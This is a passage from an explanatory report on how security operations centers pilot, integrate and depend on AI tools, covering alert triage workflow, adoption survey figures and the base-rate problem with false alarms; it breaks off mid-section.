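# The gap between piloting AI in cyber defense and relying on it

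## What does a security operations center do, and what counts as integrating AI into it?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks, investigates warnings and responds. Large organizations often run their own, while small ones may rely on general IT staff or pay an outside firm. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US not-for-profit research company, describes thousands of SOCs around the world, with no two quite alike. SOCs have always used software for part of the work, because no team can read every record its computers produce. Over the past few years SOCs have added large language models, both as assistants that answer analysts' questions and as agents that investigate on their own.

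Many teams have tried these tools, but far fewer depend on them. A pilot is a limited trial whose failure would not disrupt normal defense. Operational integration means the AI performs a defined step in the workflow, with an owner, access to data, checks on its output, and consequences if it fails.

### One alert, from log entry to report

Suppose an employee in a company's accounts department signs in to email from Toronto at 9:02. At 9:47 the same account signs in from Singapore. Nobody can travel that far in 45 minutes, so either someone else has the password or one of the two locations is wrong.

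Each sign-in leaves a log entry with the account, time, internet address and some device details. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence, such as a sign-in. It defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy. The two sign-ins are events, and the SOC's job is to find out whether they are also an incident.

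The entries go to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs and lets analysts search them and set alert rules. A SIEM can only work on the logs it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide for practitioners, gives the example of an organization that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, so its SIEM lacks the logs from the other two. Here both entries arrive, and a rule matches them. Such a rule can be very simple. One from the SIEM vendor Elastic, reproduced in detection.fyi's *M365 Identity Login from Impossible Travel Location*, groups sign-ins by user and fires when one user appears in two countries.

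An alert is an automatic warning that some activity matches a rule or looks unusual. An alert about harmless activity is a false positive. A real attack that the security operations center misses or dismisses is a false negative. Loose rules produce more false positives, and tight rules produce more false negatives. A team that handles too many harmless alerts becomes less attentive and careful, which practitioners call alert fatigue.

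The next step is triage, the first check of an alert to decide whether it is harmless or needs investigation. The most junior staff usually do this. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, describe the common four-tier arrangement: tier 1 triages alerts, tier 2 investigates them, tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers that no alert has detected, and tier 4 manages the center.

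The tier 1 analyst has to rule out several innocent explanations. The employee may use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server somewhere else. A laptop can also send its Office 365 traffic directly from home while its other traffic goes through a VPN in another country, as assafyatziv explains in *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (2022), a post on a Microsoft blog. A traveler's phone can switch between a roaming connection that appears to be at home and local Wi-Fi on another continent. In *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, Microsoft tells analysts to dismiss the alert if they can confirm the trip, and to add the VPN's addresses to the system's list if they recognize the VPN. In this case the analyst finds no evidence of a trip or a VPN, and the employee has never used the device before, so the analyst escalates the alert.

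A tier 2 analyst now investigates what the intruder did and how far the intrusion spread. Microsoft recommends reviewing all of the user's activity for signs such as bulk downloads from the new location, or new mailbox rules, sometimes with inconspicuous names such as a single period, that forward mail to an outside address. The analyst also checks the employee's laptop through EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on computers that spots and can block suspicious behavior. Nelson and colleagues warn against stopping at the first affected account, since a superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere. Suppose the analyst finds that at 9:53 someone created a rule forwarding every message that contains the word "invoice", which confirms that the account was compromised.

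Containment is action that limits an attack, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. For this alert, Microsoft advises suspending the user, marking the account as compromised and resetting the password. These steps take seconds, but the analyst needs the authority to take them, which is why MITRE wants every SOC to have a written charter signed by executives, and why Nelson and colleagues want policy to specify which roles can disconnect systems or shut them down. Locking out one accounts clerk does little harm, but if the account runs payroll and it is payday, senior managers may want to make the decision themselves. Some organizations buy managed detection and response (MDR), an outside service that monitors and responds on behalf of many customers. Their contracts have to state what the provider may do without calling first.

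Finally, someone writes a report that records the sequence of events, the evidence and the actions taken. The report may lead to notices to customers, regulators or the police. It also helps the SOC find gaps in its monitoring, for example that its SIEM has no alert for new forwarding rules.

Two measurements summarize how well this went, and both depend on what counts as discovery. Time to detect is the interval between the start of the attack and its discovery. Time to respond is the interval between discovery and containment. Suppose the attack began at 9:47, the alert fired at 9:50, an analyst confirmed the intrusion at 11:05 and the account was inactive by 11:15. Detection took 3 minutes and response 85 if "discovery" means the alert, but 78 and 10 if it means the analyst's confirmation. The intruder had 88 minutes either way, so a vendor's figure for one of the two intervals means little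 unless the vendor also says how it defines discovery.

### Four kinds of automation

People use "AI in the SOC" for tools that would do quite different things with this alert.

Machine-learning detection works at the very start, replacing the crude two-country rule. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes a detector that spends seven days learning a new user's habits, ignores VPNs and locations that colleagues regularly use, and raises no alert for two sign-ins from bordering countries. An administrator sets its sensitivity. In the version assafyatziv described in 2022, the software labels each of the two visits normal or suspicious and raises an alert unless both are normal. It would label Toronto normal and Singapore suspicious, so the alert would fire. According to assafyatziv, changes of this sort cut false positives by almost 75%, though the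 post gives no starting count. By default, a person still has to triage each alert.

SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) is scripted automation of response steps, and it is older than language models. Its scripts, or playbooks, run when a specified kind of alert appears. For an impossible-travel alert, a playbook might look up the Singapore address in a reputation database, open a ticket and message the employee's manager to ask about travel, a use Microsoft suggests. It could also disable the account. A playbook follows the same steps every time, so if the manager answers "she's in Singapore but her laptop isn't", it can't handle the reply unless somebody planned for it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured playbook can mistake normal behavior for an attack and cut off legitimate users. It also warns that an expensive SOAR platform may sit unused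 where staff are skeptical or lack the expertise, a problem SOCs had before language models arrived.

A copilot is an AI assistant that answers an analyst's requests but does not run an investigation itself. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites one such copilot, Microsoft's Security Copilot, which connects to SIEM tools. The analyst might ask it to summarize the account's sign-ins over the past month, or to write the search that finds mailbox rules created since 9:47. This can save a lot of typing, but if the analyst never asks about mailbox rules, the forwarding goes unnoticed.

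A security agent chooses and runs investigative or response steps, with or without human approval. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built one inside a university SOC and described it in unusual detail in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. The agent reads a ticket, then alternates between working out what information it still needs and calling a tool to get it. In a typical run, it checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, looks up which device held that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, which makes the job tedious for people and awkward to script. The agent then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with screenshots as evidence, and an analyst decides what to file.

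In the case of the Toronto and Singapore sign-ins, an agent of this design with access to mailbox settings could find the forwarding rule unprompted and recommend suspending the account. It could not suspend the account itself, because Banstola and colleagues limited the design to read-only tools. A failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the systems. Another SOC could give the same model permission to disable accounts, which would change the risk far more than using a better model would.

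### Five stages of use

Knowing which kind of tool a SOC has bought does not reveal how much the SOC relies on it. Nor does knowing how independently the tool works. Mohsin and colleagues grade AI in SOCs on five levels of autonomy, from manual work to full independence, and put a formula behind them:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is the autonomy that a task warrants, C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. For a task with complexity 0.4, risk 0.6 and weights of one half each, the formula gives 0.6 at a trust of 0.2, which is the top of level 2, and 0.75 at a trust of 0.5, which is level 3. The formula reflects the idea that SOCs should extend permissions as confidence grows, but oddly, it always gives 1 at full trust, however dangerous the task is.

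The larger limitation for measuring adoption is that autonomy differs from reliance. Analysts can come to need a read-only agent that never acts, and a playbook can run entirely on its own while doing a chore nobody would miss if it stopped. The five stages below are instead based on what the organization has at stake.

| Stage | Who owns the output | What data the AI can reach | Who checks it | What breaks if it fails |
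|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | The team running the test | Old or copied alerts, or a live feed it cannot change | Evaluators, against known answers | Nothing in daily defense |
| Informal use by individual analysts | The analyst who chose to use it | Whatever that analyst pastes in or connects | The same analyst, as thoroughly as they like | One person's work slows down |
| Defined workflow step | A named owner in the SOC | Live logs and tools, through approved access | An analyst on each case, under a written procedure | Work slows while staff follow the manual fallback |
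| Dependence | The SOC's management | Live sources across most of the alerts it handles | Analysts on samples and exceptions, plus monitoring of the tool itself | Alerts go unread, because the SOC no longer has the staff or practice to do without it |
| Action without approval | Whoever authorized that type of action | Live sources, plus permission to change accounts or computers | Reviewers afterwards, within limits set beforehand | Attacks go uncontained, or legitimate users lose access |

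In a trial, the agent gets last month's impossible-travel alerts and the team compares its verdicts with the closed tickets. In informal use, a busy analyst pastes the two log entries into a chatbot, perhaps without telling anyone. Integration begins when the agent becomes part of the workflow, so that the procedure for this alert has the agent gather the evidence and a tier 1 analyst review it before closing the ticket. The team can test whether it has moved from integration to dependence by switching the tool off on a Monday morning and seeing whether the queue is merely slower or out of control by Wednesday.

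Some real cases fit more than one category. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built had live access to the SOC's logs, and analysts used it on real tickets, which looks like a workflow step. But use was voluntary and the tool was not "officially sanctioned", so analysts relied on it at their own risk, which is informal use. Near the end of the study, one analyst reported, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which shows that an individual can come to depend on a tool well before the organization has decided anything about it.

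The last stage also doesn't have to come last. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting antivirus software quarantine malware automatically, provided that staff can still choose containment steps by hand, and a SOC could allow that while barely depending on AI for anything else. It is harder to decide when a language-model agent should be allowed to act automatically. Depending on AI doesn't in itself show that a SOC is mature. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that teams can grow so reliant on a SIEM's alerts that they assume they are safe when there are none, and the same could happen with an agent that closes alerts wrongly.

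### Adoption lag and the attacker's head start

Adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and defenders depending on it in daily work. A company that buys an AI agent in January and is still piloting it in September therefore has a lag of at least eight months, even though it could truthfully say in a survey that it uses AI.

The lag could matter because it affects the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit attacks. If a new model becomes available to everyone on the same day, the intruder in Singapore can use it that afternoon. The intruder has no access review to pass and can move on to the next mailbox if the model botches one. The SOC has to connect the model to its logs, test it, name an owner and decide what happens when it is wrong, and a mistake may lock out a colleague or let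 in a thief. If the model cuts the intruder's time from sign-in to forwarding rule from six minutes to one, a SOC that still takes 88 minutes is further behind, even though its own performance hasn't changed. The Australian Signals Directorate makes a related point about older tools, that automated response matches the speed of attackers who automate only to the extent that it really is automatic. The argument assumes that speed was what held the attacker back and that the defender's version of the tool is good enough to depend on. Where either assumption fails, waiting hurts the defender much less, and hurrying could do harm.

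## How many security teams have moved AI beyond trials?

Roughly a third of security teams had made AI a regular part of their work by mid-2026, according to the two surveys that come closest to measuring this. The SANS Institute, a US company that trains security staff, ran both. Estimates from other recent surveys range from a quarter to 40%, and surveys of whether AI has been worthwhile seem to contradict one another. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in who answered and what counted as using AI.

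### Two SANS surveys that almost agree

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 36% of 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations said AI or machine learning is a defined part of their SOC's operations. Another 43% said they use these tools, but not as part of a defined workflow. SANS combines the two groups to report that 79% use AI, though more than half of these users are in the second group.

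The 36% fit the stage of a defined workflow step fairly well. The 43% are harder to place because they probably include both analysts who paste logs into a chatbot and teams running an organized trial, which SANS did not offer as a separate answer. Crowley says most users work without structure, governance or consistent validation. That may well be true, but the question did not cover governance or validation.

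The remaining 21% said either that their SOC prohibits AI or that they didn't know. The survey had no option for a SOC that allows AI but doesn't use it. A respondent on such a team had to pick "unknown", skip the question, or count the machine learning in their EDR as AI, and anyone who counted it raised the 79%. The figure is also a share of respondents, although the SANS Institute writes "79% of SOCs" in its summary. Two analysts from the same SOC count twice, and they might describe its workflow differently.

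*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a broader group of 536 people in IT and security, of whom only 10% were SOC analysts. Of these respondents, 78% said their organization actively uses AI in its cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. SANS asked that 78% to pick one description of their deployment. The right-hand column below multiplies each percentage by 0.78 to give a share of all respondents.

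| Description of the deployment | Share of users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental or pilot | 21% | 16% |
| Early production: deployed but not essential | 33% | 26% |
| Mature production: part of daily operations | 27% | 21% |
| Mission-critical: failure would have massive effects | 11% | 9% |
| Fully autonomous: very little oversight | 7% | 5% |

The bottom three rows add up to 45% of users, or about 35% of all respondents (0.45 × 0.78). In the other survey, 36% of respondents likewise described AI as part of normal operations. The overall rates of use are also similar, at 78% and 79%. Bromiley reports that 41% of organizations use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% use it informally with no policy, close to Crowley's 36% and 43%.

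In its press release on the same survey, the SANS Institute (2026) gives a lower number, saying that "just 27% of practitioners" call their deployment mature production. That is 27% of AI users, or 21% of all respondents, and it excludes everyone who chose "mission-critical" or "fully autonomous".

The match between 35% and 36% is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because the two questions use different thresholds. A SOC can write an agent into its procedure for impossible-travel alerts and still regard the agent as "deployed but not essential", which Bromiley's scale treats as early production. If half of the early-production group would have said yes to Crowley's question, counting them would raise the 35% to 48%. The 35% also includes respondents who chose "fully autonomous", which describes autonomy rather than reliance. Without them, it falls to 30%.

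Bromiley's sample also leaves out organizations with no plans to use AI, because all 536 respondents had to confirm that their organization was implementing AI or planning to. Bromiley does not report how many people this condition excluded, but if it was one in five, including them would lower the 78% to 62% and the 35% to 28%. The condition also makes the report's conclusion that the adoption question "has largely been settled" almost inevitable, since people whose organizations had decided against AI weren't in the sample.

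A separate group of 57 senior leaders answered a version of the AI survey, and 76% of them, about 43 people, said they use AI. About 13 of those 43 placed their deployment beyond early production, which is 23% of all the leaders, compared with 35% of the practitioners. With only 43 people, chance could account for much of the difference, but the difference does show that a match to within one point could easily have failed to appear.

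Both samples consist of volunteers whom SANS was able to reach, and some people may have answered both surveys. Crowley (2024) warns in *SANS 2024 SOC Survey* that SANS does not vet respondents' identities and cannot guarantee that the same population answers each year. A random sample of 444 would give the 36% a margin of error of about four and a half points either way, but that margin does not apply to a sample of volunteers. A third is still a reasonable rough estimate for the people who fill in SANS surveys, but the share among all security teams may well be lower, since a team with no interest in AI has less reason to answer questions about it.

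### What the other surveys counted

A quarter of the security teams surveyed by Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, were using AI agents as part of their active defense. Another 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026), which reported the survey in October, does not give the number of respondents. The 25% is lower than the SANS figures, as expected, because agents are only one kind of AI. For example, a SOC that has written a copilot into its procedures would count toward Crowley's 36% but not Flashpoint's 25%.

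The highest figure comes from Prophet Security, which sells an AI system that investigates alerts. Its *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out. "Evaluating" could mean anything from running a live trial to watching a vendor's demonstration. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) combines the first two groups into "96% now using or evaluating AI", which is correct but shows little about how many teams depend on it.

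In a 2025 survey by ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, 30% of respondents said they had integrated AI security tools into their operations, and another 42% said they were exploring or testing them. The survey defined these tools to include AI-enabled security products, generative AI and agents that act automatically.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as beyond a trial | Share beyond a trial | Share testing or using informally | Who paid |
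|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley, June 2026 | 444 people in security operations | AI or machine learning is a defined part of SOC operations | 36% | 43% use it outside the workflow | Several security vendors |
| Bromiley, July 2026 | 536 people in IT and security whose organizations use or plan AI | Mature production, mission-critical or fully autonomous | About 35% | 16% piloting, 26% in early production | 14 vendors |
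| Kohgadai, August 2026 | 250 security leaders and practitioners | AI runs in the SOC today | 40% | 56% evaluating or piloting | Prophet Security |
| Palmer on Flashpoint, October 2026 | Security teams, number not given | Agents in active defense | 25% | 20% piloting | Flashpoint |
| ISC2, 2025 | Security professionals | AI tools integrated into operations | 30% | 42% exploring or testing | ISC2 |

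Prophet's two surveys show how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. In the 2025 survey, as Information Security Buzz reported, 55% of 282 respondents already used AI for triage, investigation or remediation. A year later the figure was 40%. The drop more likely reflects a change in respondents than teams giving up AI, since both SANS surveys recorded growth that year. The 2025 respondents were all security leaders at large organizations, while the 2026 group included practitioners, and 18% of its SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts. The question wording also seems to have changed.

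Surveys with looser wording report higher figures. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) finds generative AI in 77% of "security stacks", the sets of security products that organizations own, but a product can contain a generative feature that nobody uses. Darktrace, a security vendor, adds that some respondents may be misidentifying the types of AI they have. The market research firm Omdia surveyed 385 North Americans who evaluate, buy or manage security products, and went further, concluding that adoption of AI agents in security operations is "rampant". People who evaluate these products will have come across many agents by now, whether or not their own organization's SOC uses one.

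Vendors paid for nearly all of this work. The sponsors of the SANS AI Survey include Google, Microsoft, Fortinet and Wiz, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security. However, another SANS instructor, Foster Nethercott, designed the questions, and the published results include a rise in reported AI failures, which makes them unlike an advertisement. The vendor ties matter more for the framing, such as the talk of a settled question, than for the counts. An outside firm, ViB, conducted Prophet's survey, and Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) calls the research "vendor-neutral" for that reason. Using an outside firm makes tampering with the answers less likely, but a sponsor can still choose which questions to ask and which results to put at the top.

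### From 97% positive to 10% excellent

Survey results on AI's value differ even more. Rapid7, which sells security software and managed detection and response, commissioned Omdia to survey 500 security professionals in February and March 2026, and its *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports positive outcomes from 97%. SOC-CMM, which publishes a model that SOCs use to grade their own maturity, surveyed about 200 SOCs over almost the same weeks. According to an article in The Hacker News, about 10% of them said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% reported some value or none.

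These results may not conflict. If an assistant saves each analyst ten minutes a day, the SOC could truthfully report a positive outcome in one survey and "some value" in the other. Because the article combines "some" with "none", the 71% doesn't show how many SOCs got no value.

The two surveys also reached different people. Cyber Daily's *AI wins over security teams, but governance concerns rise among executives* (2026) reports the 97% as a share of organizations already using AI in production, whereas SecurityBrief Asia describes it as nearly all respondents. If Cyber Daily is right, the result excludes every team whose trial failed, and near-unanimous approval would be expected from organizations that chose to keep the tool. Rapid7 lists 41% of respondents as chief security or information security officers and 40% as operations managers. Threat hunters and incident responders made up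 3%, or about 15 people.

Answers to this kind of question can vary widely with seniority. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* covers a 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals for the security vendor Exabeam, in which 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts reported productivity gains from AI. Analysts see firsthand whether their queue got shorter, while executives may be relying on a dashboard or be influenced by having approved the purchase. In Bromiley's survey, however, leaders described shallower deployments than practitioners did.

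Earlier SANS surveys, which asked SOC staff to grade their tools out of 4, fit better with SOC-CMM's lukewarm result. In 2024, generative AI scored 1.80, the lowest of 47 technologies. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports a score of 2 a year later, still near the bottom, while endpoint detection and response scored more than 3. Models have improved a lot since then, so those grades may be out of date. Prophet's users were more enthusiastic in 2026, when 72% said AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But that is roughly 72 people, and they were estimating their own savings for a company that sells such AI.

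Commercial interest also affects the pessimistic interpretation. The AI vendor Conifers contributed the article about SOC-CMM's results, in which it argues that "first wave" AI disappoints because each tool works in isolation, a problem it claims its own platform solves. Conifers says that the satisfied 10% run AI in a more connected way, but gives no figures to support this. SOC-CMM's distribution and Rapid7's percentage are probably both honest counts, but SOC-CMM's is more useful because respondents could rate how much value they got.

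### Have the pilots stalled?

Some of the teams between Crowley's 79% and 36% must be stalled, but these figures don't show how many. A pilot has stalled if the team has had long enough to reach a decision and hasn't reached one. A survey taken on a single date counts that pilot the same way as one that began a week earlier.

When pilots start and finish at a steady rate, the number in progress follows a simple rule:

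pilots in progress = pilots started per month × average length in months

The 16% of teams piloting AI in Bromiley's survey could reflect either steady adoption or stalled pilots. Among 100 teams, 16 would be piloting at any given time if two started each month and each put the tool into production after eight months. The number would also be 16 if the same teams had started two years ago and not decided anything since. Pilot start dates would help distinguish these cases, but none of the figures above includes them.

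AI use in the SANS AI Survey rose from 50% of teams in 2025 to 78% in 2026. If the two samples represent the same population, no team gave AI up, and every new user starts with a pilot, then 28 in every 100 teams began a pilot after the 2025 survey. Only 16 in 100 were piloting in 2026, so at least 12 of the new users had moved past the pilot within about a year. Those 12 may have got no further than early production, and the 16 pilots could include some very old ones. Even so, the comparison gives some evidence that more than a few of the teams that try AI get past the trial stage.

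The 28-point rise depends on the 2025 figure, which SANS has described in more than one way. An infographic for the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 AI Survey* (2025) presents it as half of the respondents whose organizations already use AI for some purpose, while the SANS Institute's page for the survey states that half of organizations use AI for cybersecurity. If the infographic is right, use across all organizations was below 50% in 2025, and the true rise was probably larger than 28 points. If the 50% covers everyone, including people at organizations with no plans for AI, some of the rise comes from the 2026 survey's exclusion of those people.

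Security teams' stated plans provide another check. According to a summary of the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, a further 30% of respondents said their organizations planned to use AI for security within 12 months. If all of them had done so, use would have reached 80%, and it was 78% in the 2026 survey. Security teams do not usually follow through like this. In the 2025 SOC survey, 24% of respondents had a cloud-based SOC and 29% expected to have one a year later, but in 2026 it was still 24%, though starting to use AI is far easier than moving a SOC to the cloud. A better test will be whether the 35% in Flashpoint's survey who are considering agents use them daily by late 2028.

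The SOC survey measures integration more directly, because SANS asked the same question about defined workflows in both years. In 2025, 39.8% of respondents used AI outside a defined workflow and no more than 29.5% said it was a defined part of operations. By 2026 those shares were 43% and 36%, so defined use grew by at least six points and informal use by about three. Crowley writes that the gap between adoption and integration is wider than before AI arrived, which is necessarily true because there was no AI to integrate then. Over the latest year, however, the share of AI users working outside a defined workflow fell slightly, from at least 57% to 54%. With about 440 respondents each year, a six-point rise is roughly the most that chance alone would usually produce, so this is weak evidence of progress.

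SOC-CMM's results also point to growth. The Hacker News article reports that use of copilots rose 145% in a year and use of agents rose 118%. It gives no starting levels, so the share of SOCs using agents could have risen from 5% to 11% or from 20% to 44%. SOC-CMM itself calls the year-on-year results "still relatively short term" in a forum post, *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes*.

SANS has misjudged a pause before. The share of respondents who listed AI or machine learning as "planned" fell from 21% in 2023 to 11% in 2024. Crowley commented at the time that the people who were going to adopt it seemed to have done so, and that the rest had decided to pass. This was a reasonable reading of the chart, but the next two years of growth showed that it was wrong, at least about the rest.

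Following the same teams over several years would settle much of this. Suppose defined use rises from 29 teams in 100 to 36. Seven teams may have adopted it and none dropped it, or 17 may have adopted it and ten dropped it. Vendors, regulators and SOC managers would draw very different lessons from these two cases, but surveying a different sample each time would show only the net increase of seven. Following the same teams would also show how many pilots became workflow steps, how many ended, and how many were still pilots a year later. Only pilots in the last group should be called stalled.

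Many projects do seem to end. Among the organizations in Prophet's 2026 survey that use AI, 72% had tried to build their own tools for the SOC. Of those, 46% had retired the tool, replaced it with a commercial product or never put it into production. Prophet sells the commercial alternative, and a team that switches products has not abandoned AI. On the other hand, the question covered only organizations that still use AI, so the figure excludes any team that dropped its tool and went back to manual work.

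SANS has promised to release the SOC survey's responses with identities removed. Researchers will be able to check whether small SOCs answer differently from large ones, but not to link one SOC's answers from year to year. A panel that surveyed the same SOCs each year would take time to set up, and teams whose projects had failed might be the most likely to drop out. Next year's survey could easily ask when a team's current pilot started and on what date someone will decide whether to keep the tool. A team that has been piloting for 14 months and has no decision date has probably stalled.

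## Why do false alarms make automation both necessary and hard to trust?

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts. The SANS Institute, which published the paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. Few SOCs are close to that size, so analysts only glance at many alerts or skip them entirely.

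Most of these alerts are harmless, so sorting them is an obvious job for software. But when real attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the alerts it flags, and the people who have to act on them are already tired of false positives.

Most figures on the size of the problem come from vendors. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and estimated that 83% were false positives. The 83% is a rough impression, because the teams could not know how many of the alerts they never reached were false.

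### What analysts complain about

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently miss attacks and six disagreed.

The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's remark, not a count of alerts. Other practitioners' estimates varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

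Interviewees attributed most false positives to what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. One SOC gets a flood of accurate alerts about outdated Java because its customers run a lot of it. Another customer sells a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale sets off an alert. The SOC can't switch the rule off without missing real attacks. A more accurate detector would not help much with the Java alerts. Knowing the customer's business helps more, for example knowing that the customer has just bought the company its servers keep contacting, or that its offices in Dubai close on Fridays. An AI system needs that knowledge too, and often nobody has written it down.

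For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers, and 15 said false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint was poor visibility into the network and its devices, which 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers raised. Analysts and managers also disagreed about automation, performance metrics and whether their tools worked properly. Half the analysts considered the metrics ineffective, compared with 10% of managers. One analyst objected that managers count events without allowing for false positives, which makes a SOC look busier and better than it is.

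The two studies may conflict partly because people define "false positive" differently. An analyst who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives can truthfully say that false positives are rare and still spend all day closing harmless alerts. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed also corrected false positives by hand as they came up, so some may have called the problem minor because they were keeping it under control. One manager warned that he could eliminate every false positive, but would then miss some real attacks.

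The kind of SOC may also matter. About half of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for outside providers, compared with five of Kokulu and colleagues' 18. Providers have a reason to pass on anything suspicious, since they can lose a customer or be fined if they miss an attack. Both samples are too small to show how common the problem is across SOCs. Together, the studies do show that a team can have too many alerts without regarding bad detection as the cause.

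### Does fatigue cause missed attacks?

Analysts' reports of strain are easier to find than measurements of its effect. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications, 87 of them in depth, and proposed a definition that a SOC could measure. Fatigue sets in when at least one of three quantities passes a limit that the SOC chooses: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, or the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They write the last of these as

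ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy t hours into the shift. If an analyst classifies 90% of alerts correctly at the start and 80% after six hours, ΔQ is ten percentage points. For evidence that such a fall happens, however, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' perceptions from Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews, along with practitioner reports.

*Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that research on other human operators has found worse performance when false alarms are common and real events rare, but that few quantitative experiments have tested security analysts. It presents a platform and a set of real alerts for running such experiments. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts on six cases from their own SOC. The analysts judged correctly whether the alert was real 83% of the time, but only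 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The experiment did not compare busy analysts with rested ones, so it does not show how much a heavy workload harms triage.

An investigation after a breach can find that staff ignored a real warning but may not show whether fatigue was the reason. In 2013 attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been skeptical of the tool, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown.

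Researchers have paid more attention to remedies. The 2025 review of alert fatigue in *ACM Computing Surveys* by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris covers academic work and commercial products. *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, a page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, summarizes the review's remedies as automation, augmentation of analysts, and collaboration between people and AI. Ndichu and colleagues sorted the literature they reviewed into the same categories and found that almost none of it reached collaboration, in which the analyst and the system adapt to each other.

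### Why an accurate classifier is usually wrong

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day, of which 10 concern real attacks. It installs a classifier that flags 99% of real alerts and 1% of harmless ones. The classifier flags 9.9 of the 10 real alerts on average, and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The SOC gets about 110 flags, about 100 of them false. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy, in which people hear "99% accurate" and forget how rare real attacks are. Catching every real alert would raise the share of flags that are real only from 9% to 9.1%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer harmless alerts.

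Real attacks can be rarer than one alert in a thousand. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01%) was linked to a true attack. Some classifiers also do far better than the one above. In a 2021 study by Ban and colleagues, which the survey also reviews, a system trained on a company's alerts caught 99.598% of the alerts in one highly critical class and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of other alerts. The table applies these figures to the same 10,000 alerts a day.

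| Real alerts a day | Share of real alerts flagged | Share of harmless alerts flagged | Flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Real alerts not flagged in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 110 | 9% | 37 |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 101 | 1% | 4 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 50% | 37 |
| 10 | 99.598% | 0.001% | 10 | 99% | 15 |

The bottom row shows that base rates don't rule out a trustworthy classifier. But Ban and colleagues' result covers one class of alerts at one organization, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for all 10,000 alerts.

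### What changes when AI closes the alerts

If analysts still read the 9,890 alerts that the classifier didn't flag, it doesn't reduce their reading and only helps them choose where to start. If the SOC lets the AI close those alerts, the day's work falls from about 1,670 hours to 18, at ten minutes per alert.

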